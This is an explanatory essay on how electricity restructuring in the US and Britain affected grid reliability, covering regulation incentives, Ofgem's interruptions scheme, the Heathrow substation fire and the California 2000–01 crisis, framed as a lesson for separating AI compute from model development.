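# Grid reliability after electricity restructuring, and what it implies for separating AI compute from model development

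## The integrated utility, what was separated, and why separation might affect reliability

For most of the twentieth century, a single company, called a vertically integrated utility, usually supplied a city or region with electricity. It owned the power plants, the high-voltage lines and the local wires, and it billed the customers. Chile passed a law to break up this arrangement in 1986, England and Wales began in 1989, and roughly half of the American states followed in the second half of the 1990s. Most of these reforms opened power generation to competition and put some of the old utility's functions under separate accounts, managers or owners. Some also let customers choose a supplier. Economists call these changes restructuring. The popular term is deregulation, which is a poor fit because American regulators still set the price of using the wires.

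The reformers who restructured the electricity industry wanted lower costs. People have argued ever since about whether they also weakened the incentive to spend money on reliability. That argument has recently become relevant to AI, because some proposals would separate the firms that own AI chips and data centers from the firms that train AI models, and electricity is a large industry that has already tried a similar split.

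### Four functions and one regulated price

*The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015) divides the industry into four activities. Generation produces the power. Transmission carries it over long distances at high voltage. Distribution lowers the voltage and delivers the power over local lines. Retail supply consists of buying power wholesale, setting rates, billing customers and collecting payment. Generation accounted for 60 to 65% of total cost and distribution for about 25%, according to *Strengths and Weaknesses of Traditional Arrangements for Electricity Supply* (Schmalensee, 2019). In 1994 the United States had 250 investor-owned utilities, most of them integrated, and they made 76% of sales to final customers. Public bodies and cooperatives made the rest.

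These companies held monopolies over their territories. The usual justification was natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve a market more cheaply than two or more. Few people dispute this for local wires, since a second set of poles down every street would be wasteful. For power plants, the argument had weakened by the 1990s. Geddes (1998), in *Public Utilities*, reports that most commentators by then thought the production stage of most utility industries could be competitive.

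State commissions kept the monopolies in check through cost-of-service regulation: the regulator set prices to cover the utility's costs plus an allowed return on its capital. Cicala (2022), in *Restructuring the Rate Base*, writes the resulting retail price as

p = (V + sK) / Q

V is the utility's costs other than capital, such as fuel and wages. K is the rate base, the capital on which the utility earns its return, s is the allowed rate of return, and Q is the quantity of electricity sold. Suppose a utility has $600 million a year in non-capital costs, a rate base of $4 billion, an allowed return of 10%, and annual sales of 10 million megawatt-hours. Its allowed revenue is $600 million plus $400 million, or $1 billion, so the price is $100 per megawatt-hour, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

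Now suppose investors would accept 8%. If the utility builds a $100 million plant, its yearly revenue rises by $10 million, financing costs $8 million, and shareholders keep $2 million. If it instead spends $10 million a year on extra maintenance, customers' bills rise by the same amount, but shareholders get nothing, because V passes through at cost. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson published this argument in 1962, and it explains why economists expect regulated utilities to build too much whenever s exceeds the cost of capital. *IPPs see power supply hedging, load management as keys to affordability* (Howland, 2026) quotes a current version of the complaint from the chief executive of Constellation, who says that utilities "don't earn a return on securing a good contract". Constellation sells power from its own plants and would like utilities to buy it.

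Two things weakened the incentive. Regulators only had to allow costs that the utility had incurred prudently, so a commission could refuse to pass wasteful spending on to customers. Prices also stayed fixed between rate hearings, so the utility kept whatever it saved in the meantime. Fixed prices worked against reliability, because a utility could increase its profit by trimming fewer trees for a year or two. So among kinds of reliability spending, the old system favored hardware, above all large plants. In the early 1990s much of the country had far more generating capacity than it needed, and customers paid for the idle plants, which also served as a reserve.

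### How far the separation went

In the mildest form of separation, the utility keeps its plants and lines but must charge separately for generation, transmission and distribution, a step known as unbundling. Johnson's *You Can't Manage What You Can't Measure* describes how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power sales, applied it through Order 888. The order required utilities to pay the same rate for using their own transmission lines as they charged rival generators. A companion rule, Order 889, barred them from using their position to get better access to information about the lines.

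Regulators can also make a utility put its competitive business into a sister company and then regulate dealings between the two. *State-By-State Scorecard on Electricity Competition* (Villarreal, Chandler and Giberson, 2025) lists the usual rules, which limit the sharing of costs, risks and information and require the sister company to pay market value or cost, whichever is higher, for the utility's services. The report, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors competition, regards such rules as a fallback. A utility that owns lines can use them to raise or lower the value of other companies' plants, and it has a motive to do so when its sister company sells power.

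An independent system operator (ISO), or in its larger American form a regional transmission organization (RTO), deals with that motive by taking control of the lines away from their owners. The operator approves or sets the power plants' production schedules and runs the real-time market that keeps supply and demand in balance. It owns no lines or plants and has no retail customers. Joining one doesn't oblige a utility to sell anything, so having a power market is not the same as having restructured, though people often equate the two. The Southwest Power Pool, an RTO in the Plains states, serves only traditional utilities, and Illinois is the only restructured state in the Midcontinent operator's area. Giberson and Hartman point out in *A Defense of Utility Deregulation* that even in PJM, the largest US grid, nearly half of the states have integrated utilities under cost-of-service regulation.

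Divestiture goes furthest, because the utility sells its plants or moves them to an unregulated affiliate. Cicala identifies 123 utilities that owned generation, transmission and distribution before 1997. Under state restructuring policies, 44 of them divested some or all of their plants. Those 44 owned roughly $150 billion of generating plant, half of the group's total, and by 2002 they had divested all but about $25 billion of it. Almost all plants in the Northeast and Illinois moved to non-utility ownership, as did a large share in Texas, California and Montana. The Southeast and much of the Pacific Northwest, where power was already cheap, mostly kept the old structure.

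A sale to an unrelated company puts the plant and the wires under separate owners, whereas a transfer to an affiliate leaves both under one parent company. Affiliate rules still limit what the two businesses may do for each other.

Retail choice is a further reform that states can adopt or drop on their own. It changes who buys power for customers but leaves the wires with the old utility, so customers still call that utility when the power goes out. By Schmalensee's count, twenty-three states allowed retail choice at one time, and ten of them had repealed or suspended it by late 2018. That is consistent with the "just over a dozen" states in which Villarreal and colleagues found all customers free to choose in 2025. Texas went furthest. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 7 in 1999, and utility customers on the main Texas grid must pick a supplier, while other states let them stay on a default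 rate, according to EIA's *Can customers choose their electricity supplier?* Even there, some municipal and cooperative utilities have never opted in, according to the grid's operator, ERCOT (2025).

Some restructured states may let utilities own power plants again. New York made its utilities sell their plants in the 1990s, and several now want permission to build wind and solar farms, as WAMC's *Banned from owning power plants, NY utilities now want to build solar* (2026) reports. The utilities say independent developers have fallen short of state targets. Utilities in Pennsylvania, Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois are making similar requests.

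### What counts as reliability

People use the word for several different properties of a power system, and a reform can improve one while it damages another.

Resource adequacy means having enough generating capacity to meet peak demand with a margin. A grid with 115 gigawatts of capacity and a peak demand of 100 gigawatts has a reserve margin of 15%. Joskow (2021), in *From Hierarchies to Markets and Partially Back Again in Electricity*, treats resource adequacy as a matter of using incentives or mandates to get enough capacity to enter or stay in the market to keep blackouts very rare and short. Operating security is the ability of the running grid to survive the sudden loss of a line or plant. A grid with spare capacity can still collapse if one line fails and its current shifts onto neighboring lines that cannot carry it. Operators sometimes prevent this by load shedding, which means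 deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from rare, severe events such as deep freezes.

Most outages that customers experience come from smaller failures, such as a branch falling on a wire or a transformer burning out. Two indices track these outages: the system average interruption duration index (SAIDI), which is the average number of minutes each customer is without power per year, and the system average interruption frequency index (SAIFI), which is the average number of interruptions per customer per year.

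A hypothetical utility has 100,000 customers and three outages in a year. A storm cuts off 20,000 customers for 180 minutes, a failed transformer cuts off 5,000 for 60 minutes, and a substation fault cuts off 30,000 for 10 minutes. That makes 4.2 million customer-minutes, so SAIDI, the average outage time per customer, is 42 minutes. There are 55,000 customer interruptions, so SAIFI, the average number of interruptions per customer, is 0.55. If the operator also has to cut off 50,000 customers for two days during a deep freeze, SAIFI rises to 1.05 and SAIDI rises to 1,482 minutes, 35 times what it was.

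Utilities often report the indices both with and without such major events, and a study's result can depend on which version it uses. The indices also miss much about reliability, such as changes in the reserve margin. A fall from 15% to 5% affects neither index until the margin runs out.

### The argument, with two firms

The traditional case for integration, as Schmalensee gives it, is that power systems consist of long-lived assets with many side effects on one another and are too complex for spot markets to manage. Separation might reduce reliability because the firm that would pay for a safeguard may receive only part of the benefit.

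Suppose a measure that protects a power plant against cold, such as insulating and heating its exposed pipes, costs c. It saves the plant's owner b1, mainly in power sales that a frozen plant would miss. It saves the wires and retail business b2, because in an outage that business loses delivery revenue and has to buy replacement power at high prices. It also spares the public losses worth e from spoiled food, closed factories and cold houses. An integrated firm invests if b1 + b2 is at least c, while a separated plant owner invests only if b1 alone is at least c. Let b1 = 6, b2 = 7 and e = 20, all in millions of dollars and weighted by the chance of a freeze.

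| Cost of the measure | Separated plant owner (gains 6) | Integrated firm (gains 13) | Society as a whole (gains 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | invests | invests | worth doing |
| 10 | does not invest | invests | worth doing |
| 20 | does not invest | does not invest | worth doing |
| 40 | does not invest | does not invest | not worth doing |

At a cost of 10, separation changes the decision. The integrated firm insulates the pipes and comes out 3 ahead, while the separated owner would lose 4 and so leaves them bare. If the wires and retail business pays the owner 4 to insulate them, the owner breaks even and the business is still 3 better off than it would be with an unprotected plant. Any payment between 4 and 7 would work.

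If the measure costs 20, neither an integrated firm nor two separate firms would adopt it, even though it would save society 33. The integrated firm would gain only 13 and so lose 7. A contract between the separate firms wouldn't help, because their combined gain is also 13. The remaining 20 goes to the public, so a legal requirement or a charge on customers is needed to make that benefit count in the decision.

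These numbers are invented, but the widths of the two bands follow from the setup. Separation can be responsible only for failures in the band between b1 and b1 + b2, which has width b2. In the next band up, which has width e, an integrated firm considering only its own profits would have failed too. Anyone who blames separation for a blackout has to show that the missing safeguard fell in the first band and that nothing like the payment of 4 was available.

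A plant and its buyers might not reach a bargain, for several reasons. Bargains cost money to strike and enforce, and Knowledge Problem's *Vertical Integration and Wholesale Power Markets* presents the integrated utility as the industry's answer to those costs. Buyers can't easily check whether a plant's heating works until a freeze arrives. There are also many buyers. If ten retailers share a benefit of 7 equally, each gains 0.7, so at least six would have to contribute to cover a cost of 4, and each would prefer that the others paid. Borenstein and Bushnell explain that market rules made this worse. When a retailer bought too little power, the grid operator drew on common reserves to serve its customers and spread the cost over everyone, so a careful retailer couldn't offer its customers better reliability than a careless one.

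Unlike the integrated firm described so far, real ones did not have to recover their costs from their own gains. Under cost-of-service regulation, the utility could put the 20 into its rate base, earn 10% on it while paying investors 8%, and make 0.4 a year, while customers covered the cost. This gives the utility a reason to invest that integration alone did not. It would also reward waste, because the measure that costs 40 and saves only 33 would earn the utility 0.8 a year, twice as much, and only the regulator could stop it. Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative told WAMC that "when utilities build projects, they put the risk on the public". For reliability, putting the risk on the public was arguably intended, since the public also gets most of the benefit.

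Divestiture therefore both split b1 from b2 and ended the plants' guaranteed cost recovery. Finding worse maintenance or thinner reserves after a sale does not by itself show which change was responsible. The difference matters for remedies, because a regulator can restore a revenue guarantee to a separated plant owner without reuniting the old company. Capacity markets, which pay generators in advance for being available, do part of this.

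### The case that price exposure improves care

Defenders of restructuring would object that the example holds b1 fixed at 6 in both structures. When an integrated utility's plant breaks down, the utility buys replacement power and recovers the cost from customers unless the regulator finds fault. A merchant owner, who earns money by selling power at market prices, loses the sale. Schmalensee argues that competitive markets give stronger incentives for efficiency than regulation or public ownership, where slack in the budget covers for mistakes and managers know more than their supervisors. If market prices raise b1 from 6 to 11, the separated owner protects the plant at a cost of 10 without being paid to do so.

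How far b1 rises depends on the price during a shortage. A 500-megawatt plant that fails for ten hours loses $250,000 of sales at an ordinary price of $50 per megawatt-hour, but $50 million at $10,000. Joskow argues that prices would have to reach roughly that higher level, on the order of 200 times the average, to reflect what customers lose in a blackout. American markets at first capped prices at about $1,000 or less, which would limit the plant's loss to about $5 million. The early rules therefore removed nine-tenths of the incentive in the hours that matter most for reliability. The price cap caused this problem, and raising it would fix the problem but could reward owners who withhold power.

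Some evidence supports the optimists. Output at nuclear plants that utilities sold rose by 10% between 1998 and 2010 relative to plants that stayed under regulation, according to work that Borenstein and Bushnell cite. It is less clear that the same incentive leads owners to build new capacity. In Heatmap News' *It's Time to Re-Regulate Our Electricity Markets* (2026), three advocates of a return to cost-of-service regulation concede that markets improved the performance of existing assets, but they see a weaker record of building for growth. They are arguing for one side, but the distinction is fair, because a running plant earns its owner money every day while a spare plant may earn money only in the few hours a year when supply is short.

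The theory therefore predicts different results for different safeguards. Local wires stayed with one regulated owner that still earned a return on them, so divestiture gave it no new reason to neglect them. Consistent with this, Cicala finds that capital in wires grew faster after divestiture. Routine plant maintenance should improve, because most of its benefit is b1. Winter protection and spare capacity look most vulnerable, because they are useful in rare hours, when a price cap reduces b1, and most of their benefit goes to people who own neither the plant nor the wires.

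## Britain from 1990: price caps, fear of cost-cutting and payments for fewer interruptions

After restructuring in America, local wires companies still earned a regulated return. Britain sold its wires companies along with its power plants and capped the prices the wires companies could charge. Critics feared that the new private owners would raise profits by cutting maintenance.

### The sale

Until 1990 a state body, the Central Electricity Generating Board, owned nearly all the power stations in England and Wales and the high-voltage grid. It sold power in bulk to twelve state-owned area boards, which ran the local wires and billed customers. On 31 March 1990 the government split the generating board into four companies. National Power and PowerGen took the coal and oil stations, Nuclear Electric took the nuclear ones and stayed in state hands, and the National Grid Company took the transmission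 lines. The area boards became twelve regional electricity companies. The government sold these to investors in December 1990, and sold 60% of National Power and PowerGen early the next year. Scotland kept two integrated companies, each with its own plants, lines and customers.

England and Wales are an odd test of separation because different organizations had owned the local wires and the power stations for decades before the sale. For local power cuts, the relevant changes in 1990 were who owned the wires companies and how the regulator set their prices.

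### Why a price cap alone invites neglect

Stephen Littlechild, the first electricity regulator, was an economist who had proposed the same kind of cap for British Telecom in 1983. Under the formula, called RPI-X, a company's average charge changes each year by the rate of retail price inflation (RPI) minus a fixed percentage, X:

new charge = old charge × (1 + (RPI − X) / 100)

With inflation of 4% and X set at 3, a charge of £100 rises to £101. The regulator chooses X at a review, usually every five years, after forecasting what an efficient company would need to spend. Until the next review, the company keeps what it saves. American utilities also kept their savings between rate hearings, but a gap between prices and costs could trigger a new hearing. Britain allowed the gap deliberately, to give managers a reason to find savings that the regulator could later pass on to customers.

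The first caps were loose, and profits rose so quickly that Littlechild cut distribution charges by 11 to 17% in April 1995 and by a further 10 to 13% a year later. Companies had to find savings to absorb cuts that large.

Tree trimming is an easy cost to cut. Suppose a distributor has 2 million customers who each use 1 kilowatt on average, and it cuts its tree-trimming budget by £4 million a year. More branches fall on the lines, and the average customer loses an extra 10 minutes of power a year. The company fails to deliver 333 megawatt-hours. If it charges £25 for carrying each megawatt-hour, it loses about £8,000 in revenue. Ofgem, the present regulator, values undelivered power at £24,040 per megawatt-hour in its *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026), which contains its rules for the price control starting in 2028. At that value customers lose about £8 million a year, and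 the company is nearly £4 million a year better off.

*System Reliability Regulation*, a survey that Kaufmann, Getachew and colleagues wrote for Ontario's energy regulator in 2010, notes that customers cannot respond to worse service by switching networks, because retail choice does not extend to the local wires. Unless a regulator puts a price on quality, the company will treat it as nearly free to reduce.

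### From compensation to incentive payments

The first remedy, in 1991, was a set of guaranteed standards. A company that missed one owed the affected customer a fixed payment. The deadline for restoring supply after an outage was originally 24 hours, was later cut to 18, and is now 12 in normal weather. Guaranteed standards protect individuals from very long outages, but a company owes nothing for a fault it repairs in eleven hours, or for three such faults in a year.

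To go further, the regulator needed to know how many interruptions there were, and companies had not counted them in the same way. At the end of the 1990s Ofgem, which had just taken over gas and electricity regulation, began the Information and Incentives Project. Most of the early work was on definitions. Ofgem's *Draft of revised regulatory instructions and guidance (RIGs)* (2001) records companies still asking how to report customers who lose power, get it back and lose it again during the same incident. Ofgem also confirmed that an incident had to last more than three minutes to count. The incentive itself began in April 2002 and put up to 2% of a company's annual revenue at stake. Its successor, the Interruptions Incentive Scheme, has run since 2005 and pays rewards as well as imposing penalties. In its basic form:

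payment = a × (target CI − actual CI) + b × (target CML − actual CML)

Customer interruptions (CI) is the number of interruptions per 100 customers, so a SAIFI of 0.55 is a CI of 55. Customer minutes lost (CML) is the British name for SAIDI. Ofgem sets each distributor a target for both measures and uses the rates a and b to convert a missed target into a sum of money. Ofgem also limits how much a company can gain or lose in a year.

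The distributor that cut its tree trimming shows how the rates work. One extra minute without power for all 2 million customers is 33.3 megawatt-hours, worth £0.8 million to them. Ofgem splits any saving or overspending between the company and its customers, equally in this example, so the company keeps only £2 million of the £4 million it saved. To keep the payments for interruptions in proportion, Ofgem also halves the rate per minute, so b is £0.4 million. The rate a is £0.15 million, half of an assumed £0.3 million for the nuisance of being cut off at all.

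The target is 45 for both measures. After the cut the company records 48 interruptions per 100 customers and 55 minutes lost:

payment = 0.15 × (45 − 48) + 0.4 × (45 − 55) = −£4.45 million

The company keeps £2 million and loses £4.45 million, so the cut is no longer profitable. It would be profitable only if it saved more than £8.9 million a year, which is the total harm to customers, and then trimming less would be the right decision. If the regulator chooses the rates well, it doesn't have to know how often a company should trim its trees.

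The limits on these payments are modest compared with what the companies invest. Northern Powergrid, which serves north-east England and Yorkshire, lost £9.0 million in 2024–25. According to Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026), that loss was equal to 39% of the company's maximum reward, which puts the maximum at about £23 million. The same calculation for all six groups that own Britain's fourteen distributors gives a combined maximum of roughly £180 million a year. That is about 4% of their planned investment in the networks, which averages £4.6 billion a year.

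### What happened to interruptions

The feared collapse in quality did not happen. Giannakis, Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Benchmarking and Incentive Regulation of Quality of Service*, compared the distributors from 1991–92 to 1998–99, before any interruption payments existed, and found that better service accounted for a significant part of the industry's productivity growth. They also found that the companies with the lowest costs did not necessarily have good service, so a regulator who compared companies on cost alone could reward some with poor service.

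*Estimating the Marginal Cost of Quality Improvements* (Jamasb, Orea and Pollitt, 2012) estimated what it cost distributors to prevent interruptions and compared this with what customers would gain. Improvements between 1995 and 2003 delivered 30% or less of the possible benefit. So the cap did not make service worse on average, but it seems to have left undone many improvements that would have been worth more than they cost.

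Since the incentive payments began, interruptions and minutes lost have both roughly halved. Ofgem credits the scheme with "sustained improvements", and the scheme probably did contribute. But every distributor joined at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and remotely controlled switches were spreading anyway. These switches can restore most customers within three minutes, which lowers the count because interruptions that short are not recorded. Households usually benefit from the faster restoration, but wastewater plants and emergency services have told Ofgem that even short interruptions cause them trouble.

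Since 2023 distributors have done less well against their targets, which Ofgem deliberately made hard. In 2024–25 ten of the fourteen distributors met their target for the number of interruptions, but only three met their target for minutes lost. Over two years the industry paid a net £50.9 million in penalties.

Northern Powergrid comes closest to the cost-cutting that critics feared. By 2025 it had spent 13% less than its allowance, the largest underspend of any group, and had delivered the smallest share of its promised reduction in the risk of equipment failure (22% of a five-year target after two years). It also paid the largest interruption penalty. The company expects to catch up by 2028. But SSEN, which serves northern Scotland and central southern England, overspent by 4% and paid almost as much in penalties over the two years, so spending and service are only loosely linked.

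### Storm Arwen and the days that do not count

Severe storms fall outside the scheme. Ofgem works out how many high-voltage faults each distributor has on an average day, using ten years of records, and leaves out events that produce more than eight times that number. The deadline under the guaranteed standards also moves:

| High-voltage faults, compared with an average day | Counts toward incentive payments | Deadline to restore supply |
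|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 times | yes | 12 hours |
| 8 to 13 times | no | 24 hours |
| More than 13 times | no | 48 hours |

Without the exclusion, a company's income would depend on the weather, and investors would want a higher return for taking that risk. But the exclusion also removes the incentive for resilience, the kind of reliability that customers may miss most.

Storm Arwen struck northern Britain on 26 November 2021. About a million customers lost power, and nearly 4,000 of them were without it for more than a week. If those 4,000 had all been customers of the distributor in the example, a week without power would have added 20 minutes to its average and cost it £8 million. But the scheme excluded the storm, so companies owed only the payments required by the guaranteed standards. These were capped at £700 per customer, or £2.8 million for 4,000 customers, until the companies agreed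 to waive the cap after the storm.

Three distributors, Northern Powergrid, SP Energy Networks and SSEN, later paid about £10 million in redress for their handling of the storm. The last two belong to groups that also own power plants, so owning generation did not distinguish the companies that coped from those that did not. The price control that began in 2023 included a Storm Arwen re-opener, which let distributors ask for more money partway through the period. A UK government policy paper describes it as a way to fund improvements that would be worthwhile however the network develops.

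### The fire that closed Heathrow

North Hyde, a substation in west London, is a harder case because the warning came almost seven years before the failure. It belongs to National Grid's transmission business, which has its own price control and is outside the Interruptions Incentive Scheme. *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) is the official investigation by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that now balances the grid. In July 2018 an oil sample from one of a transformer's high-voltage bushings, the insulated connections through which current enters, contained a high level of moisture. Under National Grid's own guidance, such a reading indicated an imminent fault and meant the bushing should be replaced. Staff recorded the result but did not act on it. In 2022 the company postponed basic maintenance on the transformer that might have revealed the problem.

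The transformer caught fire late on 20 March 2025. It and the one next to it both dated from 1968, and they had neither the distance nor the barrier between them that modern standards call for. After 28 minutes the second transformer's protection systems tripped, which also disconnected the third, and 71,655 customers lost power. Heathrow had two other supply points, but NESO found that switching the airport's internal network over to them would take 10 to 12 hours, which the energy companies had not known. The airport closed for most of the next day. The interruption indices would barely reflect Heathrow's loss, because they count an airport's supply point as one customer, the same as a flat.

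Critics of the price cap can point to National Grid's longer service intervals, but the North Hyde transformer was already overdue for a basic service when these were introduced. In 2023, National Grid lengthened the interval between basic services from four to five years and between major ones from 11 to 15, according to Watt-Logic's *North Hyde transformer fire report* (2025), a blog post on the findings. The transformer's last basic service was in 2018, so the next was due in 2022 under the old rule and in 2023 under the new one, both before the fire.

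Ofgem commissioned an audit of 20 other substations to find out whether the neglect was widespread. DNV (2025), the engineering consultancy that carried it out, judged National Grid's maintenance broadly in line with good practice and found that the company had responded properly to the defects it saw. But only 72.8% of bushing oil samples were on time, in a small sample of 92, compared with 93.8% of oil samples from the main tank. Bushing oil sampling, the kind of test that had given the warning at North Hyde, requires switching the transformer off. Work that inspections showed to be necessary had no deadline, so DNV could not say whether it was late.

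These findings do not point to separation as the cause. One company owned the transformer, took the sample, wrote the guidance and missed the warning, and an integrated utility could have done the same. The official review attributes the failure to controls that did not detect the unanswered warning, and it does not show that National Grid was trying to save money. Ofgem (2025) called the cause a "preventable, technical fault" and opened an enforcement case, which had not closed by March 2026. That month National Grid agreed to pay £20 million over poor upkeep at Harker, a substation near Carlisle (Ofgem, 2026), so North Hyde was not its only lapse.

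### The rules from 2028

Ofgem will keep the interruptions scheme in the next price control, which runs from April 2028 to March 2033. The scheme's value for lost supply, £24,040 per megawatt-hour, comes from a study by the Energy Networks Association, the network companies' trade body. A higher value raises both penalties and rewards, so the companies do not automatically gain from it.

The main open question is how severe a storm must be to be excluded from the scheme. Ofgem may raise the threshold from eight to 13 times the average number of faults if it finds that moderately severe storms have become more common. That would bring the storms in the middle row of the table into the scheme, though a storm like Arwen would probably still be excluded. Three distributors proposed partial relief for storms instead of an all-or-nothing rule. Ofgem refused because it thought partial relief would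 give companies less reason to restore supply quickly.

Ofgem also wants to help customers whose poor service doesn't show up in the averages. Distributors must submit a strategy for those who suffer most from short or repeated interruptions. Funding for the worst-served customers will cover anyone with at least 12 high-voltage interruptions over three years, including at least one in each year. The old rule required at least two in each year. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, asked for a national minimum standard, but Ofgem feared that the better companies would let their service decline toward it.

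The scheme can also discourage investment. Distributors have to switch off lines to replace them, and planned interruptions count against their targets. With more construction ahead, they expect penalties for doing the work that the regulator wants, and some asked for planned interruptions not to count. Ofgem has kept an incentive on planned interruptions but has not decided its form.

Ofgem will tighten the conditions on some allowances so that customers get their money back if companies don't do the work they were funded to do. For large projects, this matters more than the interruption payments. National Grid's distribution business has asked for up to £12 billion over the five years (Mishra, 2026, *National Grid $15.6bn plan to Ofgem for UK electricity upgrade*). At the current limit of about £54 million a year, it could earn at most around £270 million from fewer interruptions over the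 same period. Ofgem will set the new targets and the size of the payments in 2027, and expects to approve the full settlement by the end of that year (Ofgem, 2026).

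## The California crisis of 2000–2001: shortage, withheld supply and no long-term contracts

In Britain, the worry was that wires companies would skimp on maintenance. California's restructuring left the wires with the old utilities but changed who owned the power plants and how the utilities bought power. Two years after the market opened, wholesale prices had risen severalfold. Within three years, the largest utility was bankrupt and the grid operator was imposing rolling blackouts.

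### The market that opened in 1998

California's legislature passed the restructuring law in 1996, and the market opened in the spring of 1998. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric served most of the state's customers. *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) describes what the new rules required of these three utilities.

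The utilities had to sell their gas-fired plants, about 18,000 megawatts of capacity. Most went to five out-of-state companies: AES, Duke, Dynegy, Reliant and Southern, whose power business later became Mirant. The utilities kept their nuclear and hydroelectric plants and some older supply contracts, which together came to about half of their former capacity. They had to buy power in spot markets for customers who did not choose another supplier, who accounted for about 90% of retail demand. The main spot market was the Power Exchange, which held an auction for every hour of the following day. California's ISO ran a second, real-time market to cover any remaining shortfall.

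The state also froze retail prices, leaving the utilities roughly $60 per megawatt-hour to cover generation. Wholesale power was expected to cost about $30, and the utilities were to use the difference to pay off stranded costs, which were past spending on nuclear plants and contracts that they could not recover in a competitive market. Once a utility had recovered these costs, its freeze would end.

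This left the utilities selling power at a fixed price and buying it at a price that changed every hour. A firm in that position would normally sign long-term contracts to fix its costs, but the rules prevented that until 2000, when regulators began to allow limited forward purchases.

### From a dry year to rolling blackouts

The exchange price averaged $30 in both 1998 and 1999. California relied on imports, including hydroelectric power from the Northwest, and 2000 was a dry year there. Average hourly net imports in August fell from 6,539 megawatts in 1999 to 3,162 in 2000, so the old gas plants had to run much more. Most dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and no new plant had opened since the sale.

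Those plants were also becoming more expensive to run. Natural gas cost about $2.50 per thousand cubic feet in 1999 and about $6 by late summer 2000. Plants around Los Angeles needed a permit for every pound of nitrogen oxides they emitted, and the price of a permit rose from $1–2 early in the year to about $35 in late August. At that price, permits added $35 per megawatt-hour at a plant that emitted one pound per megawatt-hour and $210 at a gas turbine that emitted six.

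In March 2000 the state's energy commission forecast an average price of $19 per megawatt-hour for June and $41 for August. The actual averages were $132 and $175. A utility that had to buy a net 10,000 megawatts around the clock in August and collected $60 per megawatt-hour would have lost about $860 million that month. San Diego's utility had already recovered its stranded costs, so its customers paid the market price until the legislature stepped in.

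The ISO lowered its price cap from $750 per megawatt-hour to $500 in July and $250 in August. Sellers knew that the ISO would pay more than the cap in an emergency. Joskow and Kahn think the lower cap probably created more emergencies because owners stopped offering power in advance and waited for a last-minute deal. The $250 cap was also below the cost of running about 400 megawatts of turbines near Los Angeles, including permits.

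Some large customers accept occasional power cuts in return for lower rates. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) reports that these customers had to reduce their use 20 times between January and October 2000, compared with once in all of 1999. Cuts to customers who had not agreed to them were still rare. On 14 June 2000, PG&E cut off roughly 100,000 customers around San Francisco during a heat wave, but the problem was getting power into the area.

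The statewide blackouts came in winter and spring, when Californians use less electricity. In December gas prices rose about tenfold, imports from the Northwest fell sharply, and many plants were out of service, some because environmental regulators required it. The exchange price averaged $386 per megawatt-hour that month. By then the utilities owed billions of dollars, and power companies had reason to doubt that the utilities would pay them.

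In mid-January 2001 Southern California Edison stopped paying some of its creditors, and PG&E soon did the same. The governor declared an emergency on 17 January, and a state agency, the Department of Water Resources, took over most of the utilities' power buying. The Power Exchange closed that month. The ISO ordered rolling blackouts on 17 and 18 January, 19 and 20 March, and 7 and 8 May, cutting roughly 300 to 1,000 megawatts at a time. PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 6 April. *California's Electricity Crisis* (Joskow 2001) puts the average spot price over the first four months of 2001 above $300 per megawatt-hour.

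Power prices fell in June 2001, as gas became cheaper and federal regulators limited power prices across the West. By then the state had signed long-term contracts worth roughly $40 billion, most of them at the high prices of the crisis.

A cut of 1,000 megawatts is small compared with the 43,000 megawatts the same grid had supplied at its 1999 peak. California had enough plants to meet demand in March, but too many of them were not running and too little power was coming in from other states.

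### Why idling a plant can pay

An owner normally loses money by switching off a plant that could run at a profit. Electricity is an exception when supply is tight. Almost no customers saw hourly prices, so they did not use less when power became expensive, and nobody could store much of it. A small reduction in supply could therefore raise the price of every megawatt-hour sold in that hour. A company that owns several plants can idle some of them and earn more on the rest:

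change in hourly profit = (K − W − F) × ΔP − W × (P − c)

K is the company's capacity, W is the amount it withholds, and F is the amount it has already sold at a fixed price. P is the competitive price, c is the cost of producing a megawatt-hour, and ΔP is the price rise that the withholding causes.

A hypothetical company with 3,000 megawatts of capacity withholds half of it when the competitive price is $60 per megawatt-hour and its cost is $55. These numbers come from Joskow and Kahn, who estimated from conditions in June 2000 that removing 1,500 megawatts would raise the price by about $36 at high demand and $3 at lower demand.

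| Demand | Price rise | Sold in advance | Change in hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $36 | none | +$46,500 |
| Lower | $3 | none | −$3,000 |
| High | $36 | 2,700 megawatts | −$50,700 |

In the first case the company gives up $7,500 of profit on the idle plants and gains $54,000 on the others. It can do this without any agreement with its competitors. In the third case it has promised 2,700 megawatts but produces only 1,500, so it has to buy the other 1,200 at the higher price it caused. Selling about 1,290 megawatts in advance, or 43% of its capacity, would be enough to make this particular withdrawal unprofitable.

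A vertically integrated utility is much like the company in the third case, because it has to serve its own customers at a price set by the regulator. California freed gas plant owners from that obligation and did not let the utilities replace it with long-term contracts.

Traders also found ways to profit from the rules without owning power plants. Memos that Enron's lawyers wrote in December 2000, and that federal regulators published in 2002, describe several of these schemes. In "Ricochet", Enron bought power in California a day ahead, sold it to a company outside the state, then bought it back and offered it to the ISO as an import. The price cap did not apply to imports in the same way. If Enron bought 100 megawatt-hours at $250 and resold them at $400, it would gain $15,000, less a fee to the other company, without adding any supply. "Death Star" exploited payments for relieving crowded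 transmission lines. Enron scheduled power against the direction of the congestion, collected the payment, and sent the power back to its starting point over lines outside the ISO's control, so the congestion was not relieved.

Both schemes misled grid operators about how much power was available and where it was flowing. They relied on particular loopholes that better rules could close, whereas withholding required only tight supply and owners with uncommitted plants.

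At least one buyer tried to move prices too. In *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues found large gaps between the exchange price and the ISO's real-time price starting in May 2000, and traced them partly to that buyer's attempt to hold prices down.

### How much of the bill was market power

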